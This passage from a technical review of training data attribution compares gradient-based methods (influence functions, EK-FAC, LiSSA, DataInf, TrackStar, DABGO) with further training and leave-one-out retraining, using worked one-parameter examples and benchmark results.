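Li and colleagues also tested whether retraining without the suspect images improved the model. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, they removed the 10% of images that looked most harmful and retrained. When each method used the measured output that suited it best, test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points with TracIn and 2.2 points with an influence function. Removing images at random lowered accuracy. TracIn's gain was only 1.1 points when the measured output was the loss on trusted images, so a developer with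 a full set of checkpoints could still do worse than one using an influence function with a well-chosen output.

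## Further training and the gradient methods that approximate it

An analyst with the final model and its training data can measure the model's sensitivity to an example directly, by training the model further with and without it. Wei and colleagues did this in their mislabelling experiment, but for a large model it takes more compute than most people have. Most analysts therefore estimate the result from gradients at the final parameters. Several popular methods do this, although their inventors mostly meant them to estimate the effect of retraining.

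### The further-training score

Start from the final parameters $\theta^f$ and train on a dataset $D'$. The parameters move by some amount $\Delta\theta(D', \xi)$, where $\xi$ stands for the random choices, mainly the order of the data. Wei and colleagues define the score of example $z_i$ as

$$a_i^* = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[g\big(z, \theta^f + \Delta\theta(D_{-i}, \xi)\big) - g\big(z, \theta^f + \Delta\theta(D, \xi)\big)\Big].$$

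If the measured output $g$ is a loss, a positive score means that the example helps, as with leave-one-out retraining.

The second term is needed because neural networks usually stop training before they reach a minimum, so further training changes the model no matter which examples are left out. The one-parameter model, again, ended training at $t=2$ on examples $a$ (correct value 4) and $b$ (correct value 2). One more step of size 0.1 without $b$ moves $t$ to 2.2. Comparing this only with the original model would suggest that leaving out $b$ raised $t$ by 0.2, but a step on both examples also moves $t$ to 2.2.

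An example's effect depends on which batch it falls into and what comes after it, so a single pair of runs gives a noisy score. Averaging over $\xi$ reduces this noise. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 data orders, which brought the scores closer to the gradient-based estimates. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 orders.

They reduced the noise further by spreading the omission of $z_i$ over the whole epoch (one pass through the data). They kept $z_i$ in the data and subtracted $L(z_i;\theta)/n$ from the loss of every batch, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 6,400 examples in batches of 64, each example contributes 1/64 of its loss to one batch per epoch. Subtracting 1/6,400 of its loss from each of the 100 batches removes the same total weight. The cancellation is only approximate because the parameters change from batch to batch.

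The run on the full dataset was not always a good baseline. On two of the six datasets, all the scores moved up or down together by an amount that varied from epoch to epoch. For their main results, Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted the average outcome of the leave-one-out runs instead. These scores always add up to zero, so they can rank examples but can't show whether the typical example helps or harms.

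This takes a lot of computation. For BERT, a fairly small language model, one epoch of further training on film reviews took about 12 minutes. Scoring 50 training examples with 100 data orders each took 5,000 such runs, or about 1,000 GPU-hours. An analyst could reduce the computation by using fewer orders or by training only a small set of added parameters (LoRA).

### How long to train

The amount of further training can determine whether an example appears to matter at all. In the one-parameter model, leaving out $b$ makes no difference after one further step but raises $t$ from the second step on. The effect of one example may be too small to measure after very little further training, but after a lot, the result describes a different model from the one the analyst set out to study. Wei and colleagues leave the right amount as an open question.

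In Wei and colleagues' experiments, further training lasted at most half as long as the original training. They trained some small networks for up to 500 more epochs after an original 1,000, and BERT for one more after 19. They used a tenth of the original learning rate because they reasoned that the finished model was already closer to a minimum, and in the main experiments they kept the original optimizer. Someone with only the final model may not know the original learning rate or optimizer, and would then have to choose their own. When Wei and colleagues switched to Adam for the models trained on tabular data, the overall pattern of results was similar.

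They suggest that the accuracy of the gradient-based estimates could partly determine how long to train further, since these estimates hold only near $\theta^f$. But this would be circular if further training is meant to test the estimates. It seems better to choose the length based on how the results will be used. For example, an auditor who worries that someone will fine-tune a published model for 1,000 steps can measure sensitivity over 1,000 steps.

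### The proximal Bregman response function

There is a rival standard that also requires only the final model and the training data. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. In words, it changes the model to fit $z_i$ less well while keeping its predictions on the training data, and its parameters, close to what they are now. In symbols, the new parameters are

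$$\theta_{-i} = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n D_j\big(f(x_j;\theta),\, f(x_j;\theta^f)\big) \;-\; \frac1n L(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^f\|^2 .$$

Here $f(x_j;\theta)$ is the model's prediction for training input $x_j$. The last term penalises distance from the final parameters, with strength $\lambda$. In the first term, $D_j$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new prediction $u$ has moved from the current prediction $v$:

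$$D_j(u,v) = \ell(u,y_j) - \ell(v,y_j) - \nabla_v\,\ell(v,y_j)^\top(u-v),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss as a function of the prediction. This is the gap between the loss at $u$ and the tangent to the loss at $v$. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(u-y_j)^2$ it works out at $\tfrac12(u-v)^2$, and the correct value $y_j$ drops out. For the loss that language models use, minimising it is equivalent to training on the model's own predicted probabilities in place of the real labels.

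Replacing the labels in this way makes $\theta^f$ the optimum by construction. Training on the first and last terms alone would not change the model, so there is no effect of further training to subtract.

Bae and colleagues introduced the PBRF to explain why influence functions often disagree with leave-one-out retraining for neural networks. They split the disagreement into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from fresh parameters, while an influence function describes a change from the final ones.
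2. Damping keeps the parameters close to the final ones.
3. The final parameters are not at a minimum of the training loss.
4. The influence function treats the response to removing an example as linear.
5. Software solves the resulting equations only approximately.

According to Bae and colleagues, the first three arise because retraining and the PBRF answer different questions. Only the last two are errors in approximating the PBRF, and they were smaller than the first three in the networks tested.

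Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF uses an unusual objective that Bae and colleagues chose specifically to be close to influence functions. Further training uses the ordinary training loss, so it better shows what would happen if someone kept training the model. The PBRF is closer to what a developer wants when removing one example's effect and leaving everything else unchanged.

### One gradient times another

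Deriving a formula from the further-training score takes three steps, and Wei and colleagues show that several existing methods come out of it. The first step replaces the training loss near $\theta^f$ with a flat slope and adds a penalty for moving far:

$$R(D';\theta^f+\Delta\theta) \approx R(D';\theta^f) + \nabla R(D';\theta^f)^\top \Delta\theta + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\theta\|^2 .$$

The linear approximation has no minimum without the penalty, but adding the penalty gives it one at $\Delta\theta = -\tfrac1\lambda \nabla R(D';\theta^f)$, which is one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/\lambda$.

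The second step compares the results with and without the example. The gradient of $R$ is a sum over training examples, so leaving out $z_i$ removes one term, and the two lowest points differ by $\tfrac1\lambda\nabla L(z_i;\theta^f)$. The third step converts this difference in parameters into a difference in the measured output by multiplying it by the output's gradient:

$$\hat a_i = \frac1\lambda\, \nabla_\theta g(z,\theta^f)^\top\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^f).$$

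This is the gradient dot product, or TracIn with only the last checkpoint. The factor $1/\lambda$ is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Some analysts also divide by the lengths of the two gradients, so that a few examples with very large gradients don't rank highest for every query. This division doesn't follow from the derivation.

The gradient dot product ignores the other training examples. In the spam filter, an email containing only the word "prize" gets the same score whether the training set has two such emails or 200, although removing it matters far less when there are 200.

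### Adding curvature

A more accurate approximation also keeps the curvature of the training loss, $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top H \Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R(D;\theta)$ at $\theta^f$. The minimum is harder to compare directly, so the derivation lowers the weight of $z_i$ from 1 to $1-\epsilon$ and finds how fast the minimum moves. At the minimum the slope is zero:

$$\nabla R - \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_i) + \big(H - \epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z_i) + \lambda I\big)\,\Delta\theta = 0,$$

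with all derivatives taken at $\theta^f$. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$, and treating full removal as $\epsilon = 1$, gives

$$\hat a_i = \nabla g^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\Big[\nabla L(z_i) + \nabla^2 L(z_i)\,\Delta\theta_D\Big], \qquad \Delta\theta_D = -(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla R .$$

The vector $\Delta\theta_D$ is an estimate of how far further training on the full dataset would move the parameters. If the model is already at a stationary point, where the training loss has zero slope, then $\Delta\theta_D$ is zero. What remains is the standard damped influence function,

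$$\hat a_i = \nabla g^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i).$$

Researchers usually apply the standard form even to models that are not at a stationary point, arguing that $\Delta\theta_D$ is small if the model is near one and that its product with the small change $\epsilon$ is smaller still. Wei and colleagues also left the term out of their experiments, but they suggest it as a starting point for better methods. Including it may take little extra computation. When $\Delta\theta_D$ is small, the bracket is approximately the gradient of $z_i$ at $\theta^f+\Delta\theta_D$, so an analyst could train the model further once on all the data and calculate the training gradients at the resulting parameters.

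The extra term makes a visible difference in the one-parameter model. Suppose the training data contains 100 copies of $a$ and 100 of $b$, and training stopped at $t=2$, before reaching the minimum at $t=3$. The table shows how much $t$ changes when the analyst leaves out one copy. The last four rows use no damping.

| Measure | One copy of $a$ | One copy of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| One further step, learning rate 0.001 | −0.002 | 0 |
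| Gradient dot product, $1/\lambda = 0.001$ | −0.002 | 0 |
| Further training to the minimum | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Influence function with the extra term | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| PBRF | −0.010 | 0 |
| Standard influence function | −0.010 | 0 |

The gradient dot product matches a short burst of further training. The influence function matches further training to the minimum when it includes the extra term, and the PBRF when it doesn't. The model fits $b$ perfectly at $t=2$, so the gradient of $b$ is zero there. Further training would move the model to $t=3$, where that gradient is no longer zero, and only the formula with the extra term accounts for this.

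The damping constant $\lambda$ links the dot product to the influence function. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) note that as $\lambda$ grows, the score reduces to plain gradient similarity. With little damping, the inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions in which a small change would strongly alter the model's predictions. A high score then means that an example affects the measured output without changing much else.

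A neural network's loss usually curves downwards in some directions, and the quadratic approximation then has no minimum unless $\lambda$ is large enough. If the most negative curvature is −0.5, for example, $\lambda$ must be above 0.5. Most methods avoid this problem with the Gauss-Newton approximation. If the loss is a function $\ell$ of a single model output $f$, its second derivative has two parts:

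$$\nabla^2 L(z_i) = \ell''\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + \ell'\,\nabla^2 f .$$

The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps only the first part, which is never negative when $\ell$ is convex. For the spam filter the approximation is exact, because the filter's output is linear in the weights and $\nabla^2 f$ is zero. For a neural network the dropped part is small on examples the model fits well, because $\ell'$ is close to zero on them.

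### Making the curvature affordable

The analyst needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the measured output, not the whole matrix. They can compute this vector once per query and then take its dot product with every training gradient.

**Conjugate gradient** treats the calculation as minimising a quadratic function and improves its answer step by step, using products of the Hessian with a vector. Its only error comes from stopping early, but Wei and colleagues could not use it on their image classifier or BERT because it took too long.

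**LiSSA.** This method repeats a simple update. To find $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, it starts from $r_0 = v$ and calculates

$$r_j = v + \big(I - (H+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1},$$

with the matrix scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. Each round can use a small batch of data. In a direction with a total curvature of 0.5, the factor multiplying $v$ goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and soon approaches the correct value of 2. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the correct value is 100, and the method has reached only 64 after 100 rounds. Stopping early therefore acts like extra damping, as Bae and colleagues mention. Wei and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds.

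**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to invert. It starts from the Gauss-Newton approximation and ignores all interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the matrix still has $10^{12}$ entries. The layer's gradient is a product of its inputs and its output derivatives. EK-FAC treats these as statistically independent, which lets it replace the block with two matrices of a million entries each. It then uses actual data to correct the curvature along the directions given by the eigenvectors of these matrices.

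Kreer, Wu and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2026) that the errors from these assumptions would remain even with unlimited data, and that EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reduces the errors by using EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA-style updates, but this takes hundreds of extra rounds per query. One advantage of ignoring the interactions between layers is that the score becomes a sum of separate contributions from each layer. Dixon and colleagues use these contributions to decide which example texts should steer a language model at each layer.

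**DataInf.** Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, also treat each layer separately and estimate curvature from the average product of each example's gradient $g_i$ with itself. They then swap two operations, averaging the inverses instead of inverting the average:

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx\ \frac1n\sum_i \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_i\Big(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + g_i^\top g_i}\Big).$$

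The right-hand side requires only dot products between gradients, so DataInf is fast and uses little memory. But the two sides can differ greatly. Kwon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average squared gradient per parameter. For example, in a layer with 1,000 parameters where every gradient has a squared length of 1,000, $\lambda$ is 0.1. If one direction accounts for a tenth of every gradient's squared length, its curvature is 100, and the exact inverse multiplies that direction by about 0.01. DataInf multiplies it by 9, only slightly less than the 10 it uses for a direction with no curvature.

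This helps explain why Wei and colleagues found that DataInf's scores were nearly the same as gradient dot products. Kwon and colleagues prove that DataInf's error is at most proportional to the square of the number of parameters in a layer. They therefore recommend it for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only small matrices.

Estimating curvature from training gradients also introduces an error. The identity that justifies it holds when the labels are drawn from the model's predicted probabilities, but DataInf uses the real labels. The spam filter gives a correctly labelled "prize" email a 95% probability of being spam. The email's true curvature is about 0.045, but its squared gradient is about 0.002. Emails that the model fits well therefore add too little to the estimate.

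**Single-model TRAK.** TRAK, by Park and colleagues, compresses each gradient with a random matrix and then inverts a much smaller Gauss-Newton matrix. It omits the damping term and the weights $\ell''$. The single-model version also leaves out the averaging over models trained on different subsets of the data.

**TrackStar.** Chang and colleagues combine several of these ideas. For a training example or a query $z$, they calculate

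$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta^f)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and score a pair by the cosine of the angle between their two vectors. $V$ holds the average squared gradient of each parameter. Each of the two gradients is divided by $\sqrt V$, so together they get a correction for curvature that treats every parameter separately. $P$ is a random projection down to 65,536 numbers, and $R$ (here a matrix, not the training loss) corrects for curvature again among those numbers.

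Most of $R$, 90% or 99% depending on the experiment, comes from the gradients of the queries. Chang and colleagues' questions followed templates, such as "is located in the following country", and without this mixture many of the top passages simply resembled the template. As a result, a passage's score for a question depends on which other questions the analyst included.

An analyst can store TrackStar's compressed gradients and reuse them for new queries. Kreer and colleagues report that these gradients take up as much as 87 terabytes for Chang and colleagues' training set. Nautival estimates that preparing a finished model for such methods also takes one or two extra passes through the training set, which is often more computation than the fine-tuning itself.

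### Sampling nearby models

Kreer and colleagues' local Bayesian influence function avoids the Hessian by using many slightly different versions of the final model. If the versions that fit a training example badly also tend to fit the test example badly, the training example matters for the test example.

The versions come from a probability distribution that favours a low training loss and closeness to $\theta^f$:

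$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_k \beta_k L(z_k;\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^f\|^2\Big),$$

where every weight $\beta_k$ is normally 1 and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull towards $\theta^f$. Differentiating the average output with respect to one weight gives a covariance:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[g]}{\partial \beta_i} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_i;\theta),\, g(z,\theta)\big).$$

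Leaving out $z_i$ lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so its score is approximately the covariance itself, with a positive sign.

To draw the samples, Kreer and colleagues start at $\theta^f$ and take gradient steps on batches of training data, adding a pull back towards $\theta^f$ and random noise at each step. This amounts to a noisy form of further training. At each draw, they record the loss of every training example and query they want to compare. The method does not need a separate gradient for each example, and it works with any type of layer.

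Kreer and colleagues prove that, at a minimum of the training loss, the leading term of the score is the damped influence function with $\gamma$ as the damping constant. Away from a minimum, the strength of the pull, $\gamma$, matters more. In the one-parameter model with 100 copies of each example, a very weak pull lets the samples settle around $t=3$, and the scores for $a$ and $b$ are −0.005 and +0.005, the same as for further training to the minimum. A strong pull keeps the samples near $t=2$, and the scores approach those of the standard damped influence function. Choosing $\gamma$ is therefore similar to choosing how long to train. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a rigorous way to set it.

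The method suits small, detailed comparisons. It can score every pair of tokens at once, and in a language model with 2.8 billion parameters it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". In a test with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models, partly because EK-FAC has to estimate its matrices first, but on a small image classifier EK-FAC was about five times faster. Scoring a whole pretraining corpus is impractical because 2,000 draws would require running the model over the corpus 2,000 times.

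### Training on the query

The dot product of two gradients is the same in either order, so, to a first approximation, training on an example changes the loss on the query as much as training on the query changes the loss on the example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this symmetry in a method called DABGO.

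They start with a sentence that the model has written and make two copies of the model. They train one copy for ten steps to make the sentence more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. Then they run both copies over the training data and score each passage by the difference in its loss:

$$a_i = \big|\,L(z_i;\theta_-) - L(z_i;\theta_+)\,\big| ,$$

where $\theta_-$ are the parameters after lowering the loss on the sentence and $\theta_+$ are those after raising it. Each step divides the gradient by an estimate of curvature for each parameter, to limit the damage to whatever else the model has learned. If the total change is small and equal in both directions, $\theta^f \pm \delta$, the score is approximately $2\,|\nabla L(z_i)^\top\delta|$. This is an influence function with a simple diagonal Hessian and without its sign, so DABGO cannot distinguish passages that made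 the sentence more likely from passages that made it less likely.

In Berdoz and colleagues' tests, using both directions worked better than using either alone. They suggest that raising and lowering the loss capture different information. Another possible reason is that subtracting the two losses cancels errors from curvature. However, the subtraction also cancels the only trace of an example the model already fits perfectly. In the one-parameter model, moving $t$ slightly above or below 2 raises the loss on $b$ by the same amount, so $b$ scores zero.

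Once DABGO has the curvature estimate, it needs only the losses of each query's candidate passages, not their gradients. But every new query requires two more passes through the training data, while TrackStar can answer a new query from its stored gradients. Berdoz and colleagues tested models trained on 2 million and 230 million tokens, far fewer than the 160 billion that Chang and colleagues searched.

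### What the methods need besides the weights

Some methods that seem to need only a final model rely on information saved during training. For TrackStar, Chang and colleagues used the average squared gradients, $V$, from Adafactor, the optimizer that trained their model. Developers seldom publish these averages with the weights.

An outsider can re-estimate $V$ by running the final model over a sample of the training data and averaging the squared gradients. Berdoz and colleagues calculate DABGO's curvature estimate from the training data in much the same way. The result will differ somewhat from the optimizer's record, because an optimizer squares the average gradient of a batch, in which the differences between examples partly cancel. If gradients average close to zero over the dataset, this difference scales every entry of $V$ by about the same factor, which cancels when TrackStar takes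 the cosine. The estimates diverge more for parameters whose gradients mostly have the same sign.

*dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution, can convert each example's gradient into the update that Adam would make from it. This requires Adam's running averages at the step that used the example, so the library has to make the conversion during training. It also has to convert the gradient before compressing it, because the conversion treats each parameter separately and compression mixes parameters together.

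LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses gradients converted in this way. The pretraining checkpoints in *GRASP* (2026) lacked Adam's averages, so LESS could run only in a reduced form, which adds up the cosine similarities between compressed gradients over the checkpoints, weighted by learning rate. With a single checkpoint, the sum has one term, so the learning rate doesn't affect the ranking and the method reduces to the cosine version of the gradient dot product.

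An analyst measuring sensitivity can get around this by training the final model further with Adam and recording the new averages. These averages describe the further training, which is what sensitivity concerns. Deng and colleagues found that attribution is accurate only when the formula matches the optimizer, and here the analyst knows which optimizer to match because they chose it.

The extra models that TRAK averages over are harder to replace, because training them requires the training algorithm. Wei and colleagues mention a method that uses LoRA fine-tuning to build a set of models instead. An analyst could do this from the final model, but the resulting models would all share one training history, so averaging over them would not account for the variation between separate training runs.

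## How the standard of comparison changes the verdict on a method

Any of these approximations can look good or useless depending on what an analyst compares it with. In the earlier one-parameter model, with 100 copies each of $a$ and $b$ in the training data and training stopped at $t=2$, leaving out one copy of $a$ changes $t$ by −0.002 after one further step and by −0.005 after further training to the minimum. For $b$, the changes are 0 and +0.005. The gradient dot product gives −0.002 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The gradient dot product's scores have a cosine similarity of 1 with the changes after one step and 0.71 with the changes after the longer training.

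### Eight methods against further training

Wei and colleagues made this comparison on six datasets. Four are tables of numbers covering concrete strength, building energy efficiency, credit applications and US census records. The other two are the CIFAR-10 photographs and SST-2, a set of film review sentences labelled positive or negative. They used small networks with two hidden layers for the tables, an image classifier for the photographs and BERT for the reviews.

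The researchers picked training examples at random, 100 from each table and 50 each from the photographs and reviews. For each example, they trained the finished model further without it 100 times, with the data in a different order each time, and recorded the loss on at least 100 test examples (or the whole test set, for the concrete and energy data). This gave a list of reference scores for each test example. They compared these lists with the ones from eight gradient-based methods.

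Cosine similarity is a stricter measure than Pearson correlation because adding the same amount to all of a method's scores can change it. That makes it a poor match for the way Wei and colleagues calculated their main results, because they subtracted the average of the left-out examples from every reference score. If three examples had true sensitivities of 9, 10 and 11, their reference scores would become −1, 0 and 1. A method that got all three sensitivities right would then have a Pearson correlation of 1 but a cosine similarity of only 0.08. The subtraction probably made little difference in practice, since the results looked much the same with Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores such shifts.

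| Method | Match with further training |
|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, DataInf | Highest at first, then declining |
| Cosine of gradients | Same decline, generally lower than the dot product |
| Conjugate gradient, LiSSA | Lower, but steady or rising |
| LiSSA with the exact Hessian | Consistently worse than ordinary LiSSA |
| EK-FAC | At least as good as LiSSA on the census data, photographs and reviews, worse on the other three |
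| Single-model TRAK | Poor |

The first-order methods (the dot product and its cosine version) use only gradients at the final parameters, so they become less accurate as further training moves the model away. Wei and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls faster for models that stopped further from a minimum, because those models move more. Influence functions also include curvature, so they lose less accuracy over longer training. However, none ever matched further training as well as the first-order methods did at their peak.

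Some of that gap may come from the choice of damping constant. The influence functions' similarity rose with the damping constant. Wei and colleagues used 0.01 because it worked better than the 0.001 of earlier work, but they did not tune it further. A heavily damped influence function is nearly a gradient dot product, so more damping would presumably have brought the two families closer together at the start.

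All the methods did much worse on the photographs and reviews. On the reviews, nearly all the reference scores were close to zero, except for one or two large ones. These almost always belonged to the same two sentences, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", whatever the test sentence. A method's similarity to the reference scores therefore depends almost entirely on whether it scores those two correctly. BERT had already trained on the reviews 19 times, so it probably fitted most of the other sentences too well for them to matter. On the photographs, many examples had large positive scores but few had large negative ones, and the dot product did not reproduce this pattern.

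The experiments took about 3,000 GPU-hours in total, including about 500 for running LiSSA on the photographs and reviews.

Wei and colleagues used flipped labels to check whether further training is a sensible reference. The AUC, which is the probability that a flipped example ranks above a correct one, was 0.758 for the credit data, 0.627 for the census data and 0.995 for the reviews. The gradient-based methods matched further training badly on the reviews, but the high AUC there suggests that a meaningless reference is probably not the reason. However, a flipped label has a much larger effect than an ordinary example, so the check doesn't show that further training can rank ordinary examples reliably.

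### The same kind of scores against retraining

On the concrete and energy data, Wei and colleagues also compared the gradient-based scores with leave-one-out retraining from scratch. The scores were nearly uncorrelated with the retraining results, although they correlated much more strongly with the results of further training.

If this were true in general, methods that use only the final model would be useless for predicting the results of retraining. Quirke and colleagues got more encouraging results. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, largely following the set-up of Ilyas and Engstrom, which trains for four epochs on 4,608 passages of 512 tokens. They estimated each training passage's effect on the loss on 50 test passages, then checked these estimates against 400 models retrained on subsets of the data.

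| Method | What it needs besides the data | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A training run it can repeat exactly | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | The final model, and optimizer averages if available | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

EK-FAC and TrackStar are clearly better than chance here, though not by much. By squared Pearson correlation, EK-FAC accounts for roughly 9% of the variation between retrained models, TrackStar for 4%, and MAGIC for 96%. TrackStar's score also reflects heavy compression, since Quirke and colleagues kept only 1,024 numbers per network module for each gradient.

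These methods do better than chance on GPT-2, although similar ones failed on the concrete and energy datasets. One possible reason is that Wei and colleagues removed one example at a time, while an LDS test removes many at once. In EleutherAI's *bergson-smollm2-lds-8k*, a collection of retrained models from a related study, each run leaves out a random 1% of the passages, which would be 46 out of 4,608.

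Removing more examples at once does not in itself make a method more accurate. If effects simply add up, the correlation over random subsets equals the correlation over single examples. But it does make the effects easier to see against chance variation. Let $c$ be a method's correlation with the true effects, $s$ the standard deviation of those effects across examples, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation that chance adds to a retrained output. When $k$ examples out of a much larger number are removed, the measured correlation is about

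$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{k s^2}{k s^2+\sigma^2}} .$$

If $c$ is 0.3 and $\sigma$ is ten times $s$, the method scores 0.03 against removals of a single training example and 0.17 against removals of 46 training examples at once. Such noise could partly explain the near-zero result on the concrete and energy data.

The researchers also handle seeds differently. Quirke and colleagues' training software can keep the seed, the data order and the contents of every batch the same. With all of these fixed, $\sigma$ is close to zero and the measured correlation is $c$, however many passages are removed. The number of removed passages therefore matters much less in their test than it would with fresh seeds.

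That leaves the task, which I would expect to matter most.

Every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained GPT-2 and lasts only 288 steps with Quirke and colleagues' batch size of 64, so gradients at the final parameters probably still resemble those during training. The concrete and energy networks, by contrast, started from random parameters and went through their data 1,000 times. But even with fine-tuning, EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than chance in Ilyas and Engstrom's test on Gemma-2B. For small language models trained from scratch, Lee and colleagues found that the gradient dot product, which had matched further training so well, had correlations near zero.

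### A different question or a bad answer

Li and colleagues offer a way to sort out such conflicts. They define influence by three choices: the output to measure, the change to make to the training data, and the process that turns this change into a new model. Together these form a specification $S$. The influence of example $z_i$ on test example $z$ is then

$$I_S(z,i) = \mathbb{E}\big[g(z,\theta_i^{\text{new}}) - g(z,\theta^f)\big],$$

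where $\theta_i^{\text{new}}$ are the parameters that the process produces. Two methods with different specifications can disagree even if both are exactly right, which Li and colleagues call specification mismatch. Approximation error is the gap between a method's score and the true value under the specification it is meant to follow.

To separate the two, they used their logistic regression on 20,000 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, where they could calculate the true values. They ranked 1,000 training pictures for each of 1,000 test pictures, changing one part of the specification at a time. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

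| Part that changes | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ | Overlap in top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Measured output | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Measured output | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Change to the data | Removal and reweighting by 0.00001 | 0.980 | 94% |
| Change to the data | Removal and reweighting by 0.1 | 0.771 | 59% |
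| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
| Training process | One step and re-optimising | 0.043 | 38% |

The hard margin is a class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The soft margin compares the class's logit with those of all the other classes together. Loss and soft margin give identical rankings because the loss depends only on the soft margin and always falls as it rises.

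A $\tau$ of 0.043 means that one gradient step and re-optimisation put only 52% of pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%. Yet their top 5% lists share 38% of their pictures, when chance would give 5%. Pictures with large gradients probably rank near the top under both methods. An analyst who reads only the top of each list may therefore see considerable agreement between methods whose full rankings are almost unrelated.

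Li and colleagues then kept the specification fixed and compared each approximation with the true value it estimates. When the measured output was the loss or the hard margin, the first-order estimate of the effect of a gradient step became less accurate as the step grew. It stayed accurate for the logit, which is a linear function of the parameters in this model. The influence function also became less accurate as the change in an example's weight grew.

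A check on a small neural network for CIFAR-10 gave mostly similar results, with a $\tau$ of 0.058 between one step and re-optimisation. But removal and reweighting, which had agreed closely on FashionMNIST, now had a $\tau$ near zero, and their scores had the same sign for only 5% to 11% of the examples. This is probably not a true specification mismatch. The network had probably not reached a minimum, so re-optimising it would change the output whichever example was removed or reweighted. Once the sign conventions of the two kinds of score were aligned, that shared change would push them in opposite directions, as in the results. Wei and colleagues adjust for this effect, while the definition above compares the new model only with the original one.

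Wei and colleagues' two tests measure the same output and make the same change to the data, but use different training processes. The fall from good agreement to almost none is therefore mostly a mismatch, apart from noise in the retrained outputs. That label applies if the dot product is supposed to predict the effect of one further training step. If it is supposed to predict the effect of 500 epochs, the same decline is approximation error.

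The choice of measured output alone can determine which method performs best, as in Li and colleagues' search for wrong labels in CIFAR-10. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.2 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

| Measured output on the trusted images | Gradient similarity | TracIn | LiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.401 | 0.349 | 0.535 |
| Logit of the correct class | 0.345 | 0.602 | 0.421 |
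| Hard margin | 0.402 | 0.468 | 0.587 |

TracIn ranks last with the loss, the usual choice, but first with the logit, where it has the best result in the table.

The right output to measure also depends on what the analyst is looking for. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, giving a tenth of the examples a wrong answer and another tenth an explanation that belonged to a different question. Gradient similarity scored 0.596 at finding the mismatched explanations when they measured the loss on the explanation, but 0.242 when they measured the model's preference for the correct answer. For finding wrong answers, measuring the answer gave scores of 0.64 to 0.94 across the methods, while measuring the explanation gave 0.11 to 0.13, about what a random order would get.

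### What the linear datamodeling score grades

The reference outputs in an LDS test come from new models trained on subsets of the data, not from the model the analyst wants to explain. In the definition Vary and colleagues use, these outputs are expected values over the randomness of training, so two checkpoints made with the same recipe but different seeds have the same reference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LDS can assess a method for a model configuration and training algorithm, but not for one specific trained model.

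A perfect description of one checkpoint can therefore score badly when it is compared with an average over seeds. Suppose a training recipe has two equally likely seeds. With the first seed, leaving out $a$ raises the loss by 4 and leaving out $b$ raises it by 1. With the second, the increases are 0 and 5. So $a$ mattered more for the first checkpoint, but on average leaving out $a$ raises the loss by 2 and leaving out $b$ raises it by 3. The correct scores for the first checkpoint would get an LDS of −1 if it were computed from these two removals.

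How much this matters depends on how similar the runs are. If the true scores for two runs correlate at $r$, the scores for one run correlate at about $\sqrt r$ with the average over many runs. Lee and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.09 between rankings from different runs. At that level, perfect scores for one run would get an LDS of only about 0.3 against the average.

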